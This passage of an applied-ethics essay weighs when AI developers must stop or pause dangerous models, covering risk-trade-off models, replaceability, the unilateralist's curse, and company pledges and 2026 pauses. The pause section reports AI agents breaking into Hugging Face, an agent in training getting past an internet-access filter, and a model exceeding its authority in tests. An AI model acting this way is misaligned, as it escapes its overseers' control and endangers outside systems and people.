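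Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's people to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom has replied that a patient also needs to know the risks and benefits before deciding, and that such an analysis is useful whoever has the final say. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a favourable result doesn't give anyone the authority to launch, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient.

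A developer that stops its own work is like a surgeon who declines a risky operation. The people who die waiting may have a claim to her help, but she doesn't kill them, and she refuses because she might kill others. Her refusal would be hard to defend if the operation were safe and she had no other good reason to refuse. Similarly, a developer might be wrong to withhold a medical system that would save many lives if testing had shown that it was safe and further delay would not reduce any serious danger. Stopping would then be wrong in far fewer cases than one might infer from the 97 percent figure.

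### Growth against extinction

The benefits of AI might also be mainly economic. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. People can run it for as long as they like and then switch it off for good. In the model, they should continue until

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

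with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States that value is about six today. At 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under one common assumption (logarithmic utility), consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, consumption needs to rise only 57 percent, so people run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side is 5, already below today's value of 6, and they should shut the AI down immediately under either assumption.

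Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so his model can't establish whether to stop. It does show that doubling a small risk can change the best choice from 40 years of use to none. It also shows why Bostrom's argument depends on medicine. If extra money quickly loses value as people get richer, even unlimited wealth justifies only a modest risk. But longer life directly offsets the danger of death, and Jones finds that it can justify much larger risks.

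Jones assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI and that waiting doesn't make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes both assumptions. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in a case close to Jones's 40-year one. Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work before people switch on an AI that brings 30 percent growth. If the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it is worthwhile when extra wealth keeps much of its value, because people then plan to run the AI for a long time and benefit from the lower risk throughout. When extra wealth soon loses its value, the pause does slightly more harm than good.

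Houlden also estimated the best length of pause at five years in one case and thirteen in another. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had affected these results, so they are only a rough guide. He warns against taking any of the figures literally, since a pause makes AI safer only if people do the safety work.

### Six weeks, two years and no fixed end

A six-week stop of all work towards superintelligence would be easy to justify. About seven million people would die of all causes during it, and they would lose whatever superintelligence could have given them. But if launching carries a 20 percent risk, the stop raises life expectancy if it lowers that risk to 19.8 percent at the death rate in Bostrom's timing model, or to 19.9 percent at the actual death rate. In economic terms, Houlden's example suggests that a six-week pause would need to cut the yearly risk by about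 a fortieth to be worthwhile, if gains and losses shrink in proportion to the length of the pause. A team could plausibly achieve that by using the time to find one serious fault, but not by merely waiting.

About 124 million people would die during a two-year stop. The stop would have to lower the risk from 20 percent to 16 percent at the model's death rate, or to about 19 percent at the actual one. This is achievable if research is going well, and in Bostrom's models a pause of this length is often the best choice once a system exists. Houlden's five-year case supports the same conclusion. But a two-year stop that started too early, or that also interrupted safety research, could fail to lower the risk enough. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause might push the work into secret military projects, or let faster chips accumulate so that progress is more abrupt when it resumes.

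On Bostrom's simplest calculation, a permanent stop is better than launching now only if the risk is above 97 percent. Discounting lowers that threshold to 44 percent, and doubts about life extension can lower it much further. In Jones's model, by contrast, if AI brings growth of 10 percent a year but does not lengthen life, a permanent shutdown is the right choice once the yearly risk reaches about 1.7 percent (10 divided by today's value of six). Anyone who gives great weight to future generations would also reject a permanent stop if they think superintelligence would eventually make those generations' lives far better.

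A stop with no fixed end date need not be permanent, because it could last only until the danger falls below a stated level. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan has no fixed launch date. People launch if the tests go well and keep waiting if they don't. The risk is that the stop never ends. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and so will always have reason to prefer a little more delay. They could guard against this by announcing in advance what evidence would end the stop, and by letting somebody else judge whether that evidence has been found.

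## Whether one developer must stop when others will not

In the running example, no competitor is about to release a similar model. Most developers do have competitors close behind them, and a company in that position can argue that stopping would achieve very little:

1. If the company withholds its model, a rival will probably release one that is just as capable and just as dangerous.
2. So withholding the model would prevent little harm.
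3. A company doesn't have to bear a large cost to prevent a little harm.
4. So the company may release its model.

This *replaceability argument* is common in the industry, according to its critics. Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, writes in Persuasion (2026) that the leading AI companies all share the motive "If I don't build it, someone else will." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has given much the same reason for taking part in the race to superintelligence.

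Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would release an equivalent model if the company withheld its own. Withholding then prevents only 10 of the 100 expected deaths, a benefit of $100 million. Users' expected loss also falls, from $2 billion to $200 million, because they would probably get the rival's model. But the company still loses $1 billion. The total cost is $1.2 billion, or 12 times the expected harm prevented, rather than the three times it would be without a rival.

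| Chance of replacement | Harm prevented | Users' loss | Company's loss | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 3 |
| 50% | $500 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | 4 |
| 90% | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion | 12 |
| 99% | $10 million | $20 million | $1 billion | 102 |

The ratio rises only because these figures leave out the rival's gain. If the rival would earn the same $1 billion, its expected gain is $900 million, and the two companies together lose only $100 million. The total cost is then $300 million, still three times the harm prevented. So replaceability makes no difference to someone who counts everyone's gains and losses equally. It matters to people who ask how much the company itself must sacrifice, such as defenders of prerogatives.

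### What the rival would have to be like

The calculation assumes that the rival would release its model instead of the company's, but competitors usually both release their models. If the rival will release regardless, and each model carries its own 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, withholding one prevents the full 100 expected deaths. Users lose little because they still have the other model. If they lose $200 million, the cost is only 1.2 times the harm prevented, so competition can strengthen the case for withholding. This doesn't hold if the danger comes from criminals who could use either model, since a second one would add little to what they can already do.

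The rival may also release its model later. Suppose it is certain to release an equivalent model six months after the company would have, and that the danger and benefits are spread evenly over the two years before something better replaces both models. Withholding would still remove a quarter of the danger. It would prevent 25 expected deaths, valued at $250 million, at a cost of $1.5 billion, so the ratio of cost to value would be 6. If software makers also used the six months to repair flaws, and this halved the danger of the rival's model, withholding would prevent 62.5 expected deaths and the ratio would fall to 2.4, which is lower than in the original example with no rival.

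Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think this is far too short, because they expect making superintelligence safe could take decades. But six months could help a great deal with a single model whose flaws people can repair.

Finally, the rival's model may be safer or more dangerous than the developer's own. Suppose the chance of replacement is still 90 percent. If the rival's model is half as dangerous, withholding prevents 55 expected deaths instead of 10. If it is more than about 11 percent more dangerous, withholding causes more expected deaths than it prevents.

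### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would do the work anyway. Glover points out that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could use the same excuse, since someone is always willing to take those jobs. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that he still holds that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He replies that acts that seem to make no difference usually make more than people think.

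A refusal can influence other people. If a scientist turns down a weapons research job on principle, the field becomes slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that most people's refusals attract little notice, but says that a refusal by somebody like Bertrand Russell might have mattered enormously. A leading AI developer's refusal would be more like Russell's. If its example cut the chance of a rival's release from 90 to 80 percent, withholding would prevent 20 expected deaths instead of 10.

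Glover also describes *spirals*, in which each person's act makes others more likely to do the same, as in a run on a currency. If one company stopped, a second might find it easier to justify stopping to its investors, and then a third. He warns that nobody can say in advance where a spiral will start. A spiral could also run toward more development, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising what such models can do.

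Bernard Williams used a similar case to attack utilitarianism. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* gives his story of George, an unemployed chemist with small children who is offered work on chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but an older colleague tells him that if he refuses, a less scrupulous chemist will certainly take the job. A utilitarian would apparently tell George to accept. Williams objects to the idea behind this advice, which he calls *negative responsibility*. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that this idea makes us responsible for things that other people do.

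Whether Williams is right about this makes a large difference to the running example. Suppose that deaths a company causes count for more than deaths it merely fails to prevent. If the extra weight applies only to the 10 expected deaths that withholding would prevent on balance, it must be more than 12 before the company has to withhold. But if the company answers for everything its own model does, the weight applies to the full $1 billion of expected harm. The rival's deaths then count once, as deaths the company fails to prevent, and the company must withhold if the weight is more than

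0.9 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.1

where the figures, in billions, are the harm expected from the rival's model, the users' loss and the company's loss. Without a rival the weight had to be more than 3. So on Williams's view the presence of a rival makes the duty to withhold stricter, because users lose less.

Glover's main objection to Williams is that people who refuse to take part may be putting their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. This objection is powerful when refusing makes things worse for the potential victims. It does not apply to the basic replaceability argument, where withholding a system makes them slightly safer and the company bears most of the loss. If two assassins are both ready to shoot the same man, neither is excused by the other's readiness to do it. The likelihood of being replaced is a much better excuse for declining to take on a loss to protect people when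 that protection would probably fail anyway.

### Overstated rivals

A company that justifies building a system by arguing that a rival would build it anyway has reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are. Raising the estimated chance that a rival will do so from 90 to 99 percent makes withholding the system look more than eight times as wasteful.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that the threat of China winning such a race has been exaggerated. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. China's public statements may not reveal its plans,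 and a company's claim can be true even if it has a motive to exaggerate, but that motive is a good reason to have someone else check the claim.

One way to test a company's claim about how likely it is that some rival will release a dangerous model is to work out what it implies about each rival. If four rivals decide independently and are equally likely to release one, a 90 percent chance that at least one does so means each has about a 44 percent chance. A company that claims 90 percent should be able to say which rivals are that reckless and how it knows.

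The prediction that others will not stop can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies each release a system because they expect the other to, both predictions come true, but neither company would have had this excuse if the other had rejected it.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Some people make the stronger claim that a careful developer *should* keep building the most powerful systems, since otherwise only careless developers will. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument for the United States in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he recommended competing fiercely to stay ahead, partly because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to spend longer on safety.

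Suppose a careful company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and a careless rival's has a 3 in 10,000 chance. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of releasing its model when the company withholds its own, and no chance otherwise, withholding leads to 270 expected deaths and releasing to 100, so the company should probably release. But if the rival will release either way, withholding leads to 300 expected deaths and releasing to 400. Releasing would then save lives only if it helped the company cut the risk from the rival's model by more than a third, perhaps by showing that good safeguards are affordable or by persuading governments to require them.

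So the claim needs evidence that the company influences others, not just that it is more careful than they are. It would help to show that rivals had copied its safeguards, that its own releases hadn't made them hurry, and that it had given up part of its lead when tests went badly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would give up a lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also fear that talk of a race could push China into one. Espionage might also quickly wipe out a lead.

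Even with good evidence, the argument may justify building a model but not releasing it. A company can study a powerful model itself and give a few partners access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, although Guirado notes that unauthorised users gained access to it within weeks. A company may need revenue from releases to stay at the frontier, but then it has to show that the research this revenue funds is worth the danger. The argument is also too easy to accept, because if five developers each believe that they alone are careful, all five will keep going to protect the world from the others.

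### The unilateralist's curse

Five careful developers could still produce a disaster without any of them being greedy. Suppose each has built a similar model that is in fact too dangerous to release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one member of a group can act for all of them, the most optimistic member decides, and that person is likely to be too optimistic. Their examples include the landowner Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

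The same calculation applies to mistaken stops. If any of five bodies can veto a release, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The table shows the results under different rules if both kinds of mistake have a 10 percent chance and the five bodies err independently.

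| Rule for releasing | A dangerous model gets out | A safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does well on both counts. If a mistaken release could kill a million people while a mistaken stop would cost users money, requiring four votes to release the model may be worthwhile. If the model would save many lives, a simple majority seems better.

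These figures exaggerate the benefit of voting, because real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors aren't independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong release would be 10 percent under every rule. The calculation also leaves out commercial pressure, which pushes every developer towards releasing.

When there is no vote, Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which anyone who could act alone should become more reluctant to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. In their main numerical example, a person deciding alone should act whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. With four people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds the typical error. A developer that finds its model safe while four others withhold similar ones should therefore ask what dangers they may have noticed that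 it missed.

The unilateralist's curse is mainly a reason not to release a model alone. A company that wants to stop while others carry on has much less reason to defer to them, because stopping withdraws only its own model and doesn't block anyone else's, so a mistake does far less harm.

History also poses a problem for the principle, because, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its case on that concession. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too hostile to dissent, so a bias towards acting alone could have done good. Neither point does much to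 justify an AI developer acting alone, since its investors and customers reward it for releasing first and the harm from a bad release might be impossible to undo.

### Fair shares

A company that stops while its rivals continue may feel it is doing more than its share. Liam Murphy defends this complaint in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), arguing that our duty to help others requires no more of each of us than it would if everybody did their part. Suppose five developers ought to contribute equally to a $500 million fund for defending computer networks, and two refuse. On Murphy's view, each of the other three still owes only $100 million. His critics think those three must cover the shortfall by paying about $167 million each.

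The usual counterexample to Murphy's view involves two children drowning in a pond and two bystanders. If the other bystander walks away after you have saved one child, it would be monstrous to leave the second because you had done your share. Anja Karnein argued in 2014 that the unfairness gives you a complaint against the person who walked away, but not against the child. Her argument is convincing when the extra burden is small, but Murphy's view is more attractive when the burden is heavy and the same people refuse to contribute every time.

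Murphy's principle is about helping people, though, while withholding a dangerous model is mainly a way to avoid harming them. Driving drunk is wrong even if other drivers do it. In the simplest case, then, a company has the same duty to stop even if others do not.

Other developers' refusal to stop can indirectly weaken one developer's duty to stop by making it more expensive. If five developers all paused, customers would have to wait, and each company might lose only $400 million. If one pauses alone, its customers leave and it loses $1 billion. Glover, discussing a group pushing a car uphill, points out that anyone who drops out makes the work harder for the rest. Rivals that continue through a pause similarly wrong the company that stopped, because they take its customers. But the strangers at risk have taken nothing from the company, so it can't simply pass the unfairness on to them.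 Its larger loss still counts against the duty to stop, with whatever weight the company's losses deserve.

Other developers' behaviour can even make the duty stricter. Suppose the public should face no more than a 10 in 10,000 chance of a disaster from all five developers together, split equally into 2 in 10,000 each. If the other four each impose a 2.5 in 10,000 chance, they reach the total limit, and the fifth must not release a model it would otherwise have been allowed to release. This is unfair to the fifth developer, but it would be worse to expose the public to still more danger for the sake of fairness between developers.

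### Stopping alone, stopping together and seeking an agreement

A company with no duty to stop alone may still have a duty to stop if others do. If the company counts its own loss in full, ignores the rival's gain and has a 90 percent chance of being replaced, it must withhold once the chance of the accident exceeds 12 in 10,000. If the company and its possible replacements all withhold, they prevent the whole danger at a cost of $3 billion, and the threshold falls to 3 in 10,000. When the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, a lone stop would therefore cost $1.2 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected harm, while a joint stop would cost $3 billion to prevent $10 billion.

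If two companies each have a duty to stop only if the other does, both can carry on indefinitely without breaking it. So when a joint stop is worth having, each company should also help to bring it about. Helping costs much less than stopping, so expense is a poor excuse for refusing, even for a company that couldn't afford to stop alone. A company can announce what would lead it to stop, let outsiders check whether it has kept its word, and ask its government to bring the others in. It may need the government's help because competition law can treat a private agreement not to sell as a cartel.

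Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming. But those scientists had far less money at stake than AI developers have, and they were pausing for months rather than decades.

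Barnett and Scher advocate a worldwide halt, and they and their colleagues have drafted a treaty for one. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than several near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top-grade AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence, but existing models could stay in use.

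Stopping alone looks pointless, so each country would agree to stop only if it could see that the others had. The monitoring is meant to provide that evidence. Scher and colleagues think their plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will is missing and that the plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They expect that developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough.

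Rendall and colleagues also warn that, as methods improve, people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors can't easily track. They therefore put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if a treaty fails. A company could contribute immediately by sharing its best safety methods with its rivals. If a rival is going to release a model anyway, sharing these methods may prevent more deaths than withholding its own model would, and cost far less.

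## What developers have promised and what they have done

A company with no duty to stop can acquire one by promising to stop. You have no duty to help your neighbour move house, but if you promise to help on Saturday, it is wrong not to turn up. Suppose the chance of the accident in the running example is 1 in 1,000 and the company may count its own loss at ten times its size. Withholding the model is then optional. If the company had publicly promised to withhold any model that dangerous, it would have to do so, even though the danger and the loss would be the same.

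A company could also make a general promise to put safety ahead of profit. It could then no longer count its lost profit ten times over, and would have to withhold the model once the chance of the accident exceeded 3 in 10,000, instead of 12 in 10,000. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) came close to making this promise when he wrote that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". But he was describing the company's past efforts, not committing it to future ones.

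A promise is less binding when keeping it would waste other people's money. At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, withholding the model costs three times the expected harm, with $1 billion of that cost falling on the company and $2 billion on users. The company can promise to give up its own $1 billion. It is less clear that a promise could justify costing users $2 billion, though they have no right to a model the company never offered them.

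### Who can release a company from its promise

The person you made a promise to can release you from it. If you promised to help your neighbour move house and she then hires a removal firm, she can tell you not to come. When a company makes a promise to the public, nobody can release it on everyone's behalf. A majority of voters might accept the extra danger of the company breaking its promise, but the company made that promise to the minority too.

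In practice, companies drop their promises by publishing a new version of the policy that contained them. This is easier to defend if the company said from the start that it might revise the policy, because people could then rely only on the current version and on fair warning of changes. People have time to object or to ask for a law if the company drops a promise two years before it has a model dangerous enough for the promise to apply, but not if it does so a week before a release.

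Employees may have relied on a company's promises more than the public did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that Amodei asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. A researcher who accepted a lower salary for that reason has a complaint of her own if Anthropic abandons the practice, and she can waive it, but she cannot waive the complaints of strangers.

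Investors can hardly complain when a company keeps a promise it warned them about. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue growth. Anthropic's directors must also weigh the company's public-benefit purpose and the interests of others it affects. Anyone who bought shares on those terms accepted that the company might give up some profit for safety.

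### What an escape clause does

Some escape clauses make a promise meaningless. American courts won't enforce "I will pay you if I feel like it", which they call an *illusory promise*, because it commits the speaker to nothing. But "I will pay you if I am satisfied" can be a real promise. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he obtained leases he found satisfactory. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing. California's Supreme Court disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases honestly.

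Anthropic made a promise of this kind in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model until January. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Amodei wrote that the company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfied. Anthropic would still break the promise if it resumed training while it thought its safeguards were inadequate, but outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

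Amodei's essay also makes a much bigger promise. He believes that people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to find out if he is wrong. This is a serious gap, because a company that promises to stop if it finds evidence of danger can avoid stopping by not looking for any. The promise would be much stronger if Anthropic also committed to looking for such evidence and let people with no financial stake in the answer look too.

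Other escape clauses depend on what competitors do. Outsiders can check these more easily, but these clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Tech Trenches made this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would.

### "Commit", "may" and "would"

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the strongest public promise to stop. They signed voluntary commitments to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. They made no exception for high costs or for competitors. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could avoid ever having to stop by setting them high.

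Anthropic had already gone nearly as far in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, in which it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety measures. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

The October 2024 version had a wider exception. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The reason given was a form of the replaceability argument, that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would still have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

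Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months is not a significant lead, the company has promised to pause only in circumstances that rarely arise.

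A company can't cancel its Seoul commitment by rewriting its own policy, because it made that commitment to other people. Anthropic could say it still honours the commitment as long as it judges the risk tolerable. That defence would be weak if Anthropic judged the risk tolerable only because its rivals were running the same risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. "May" gives the company permission to relax them, but only under four conditions:

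1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risk has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The third condition makes the clause narrower than it looks. OpenAI could use a rival's release to justify its own if criminals would do the same damage with either model, but not if a second model would add its own chance of an accident. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, but it has to announce that it has relaxed its rules.

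Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help a company discover that it ought to stop, but a company could adopt all of them and never stop anything. If the companies' obligation is to the US government, a president could also release them from it, and most of the people at risk would have no say because they live in other countries.

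Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic have also told a British parliamentary committee what they would do if the security services or the government's AI Security Institute warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's representative said the company could halt the model's training or rollout, or decide not to release it, if OpenAI controlled it. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model on convincing evidence of danger. Neither acknowledged a duty to act, although Anthropic's representative stated an intention to do so, while OpenAI's described what the company had the power to do.

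Both men added that other firms sometimes host their models, and that the developer can't always switch those copies off. But a developer chooses the terms on which it supplies a model, and could require every host to obey a stop order. If it doesn't, it is partly to blame when it can't stop the model.

### Six costly stops in 2026

A company's record is better evidence of what it will do than its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI between them announced at least six costly stops in 2026.

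| Stop | Trigger | Length | Cost stated by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | The model's skill at finding software flaws | February to June | A "significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | No sum |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | An agent got round internet limits on 20 September | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | No sum |
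| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No fixed end | No sum |
| Anthropic postpones some releases | Models below the standard it had set | No fixed end | "Costly delays", no sum |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | A "very substantial" delay, no sum |

### Restricting Mythos

In April, Anthropic said it would not broadly release Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic made the model class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

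*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's reply in October to a critic at Encode AI, an advocacy group. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, and estimated that holding Mythos back had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, Amodei described such decisions as choices "aligned with our mission".

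The restriction looks more like a duty, even though this is how people talk about acts that go beyond what is required. A company that gave everyone a tool for breaking into every major browser, before anyone had fixed the flaws, would be knowingly helping attackers. If an unrestricted release would have been wrong, Anthropic gave up a lead it had no right to keep. The company also gave up less than it would have in a full shutdown, since it kept the model in use among its partners.

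Self-interest could also explain some of the decision. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* points out that Anthropic and its partners want to be seen as responsible, and that a limited release makes the model harder for rivals to copy. The article calls the partners a cartel but suggests that informal cooperation may be better than waiting for governments to act. Anthropic could also use any computing power left over from Mythos to serve paying customers of its other models.

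### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

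The next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether training has resumed.

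These two pauses come closest to being duties, and OpenAI seems to acknowledge a duty in its condition for resuming. A factory owner whose machine has just injured somebody has to switch it off until he knows why, and he gets no special credit for doing so. But he also has selfish reasons, since a second injury would bring lawsuits and inspectors. OpenAI was in a similar position, because members of Congress had already proposed a law on shutting down rogue AI systems and another break-in would have strengthened their case.

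According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI described its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra differently, saying it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, and its researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Companies talk about balancing when they design products, and this may have been an ordinary product decision. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, because they may have to pay for the damage. So we can't infer much from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered strangers.

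### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one. He also announced a separate delay in training its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* connects his phrase "costly delays" with the postponed launches. The company kept selling and updating its existing products. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Mythos and Fable on 9 November.

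The training delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but smaller research projects are continuing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others. The company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models.

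Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as a choice. He calls them "voluntary and unilateral", and according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company delayed training "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not in response to any incident. Yet he titled both of his essays *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and wrote in the first that the risks require more prudence than investment in safety alone. If developers are obliged to slow down, Anthropic is only doing its share.

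The two descriptions are consistent if Amodei thinks that developers have a duty to slow down together, but that each may continue until the others agree. His September plan had this structure. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators on its own, but that the parts about slowing down depended on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus the same way. The November delay went further, because Anthropic accepted it without waiting for its rivals.

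But protecting the model was also in Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and EconoTimes reports that the company gave the theft of model weights as the reason in that filing. A thief who copied the weights would take the company's most valuable property. Even a company with no concern for the public might accept a six-week delay to prevent that. Anthropic's work on alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend, is less obviously self-interested, although customers also prefer models that act as intended.

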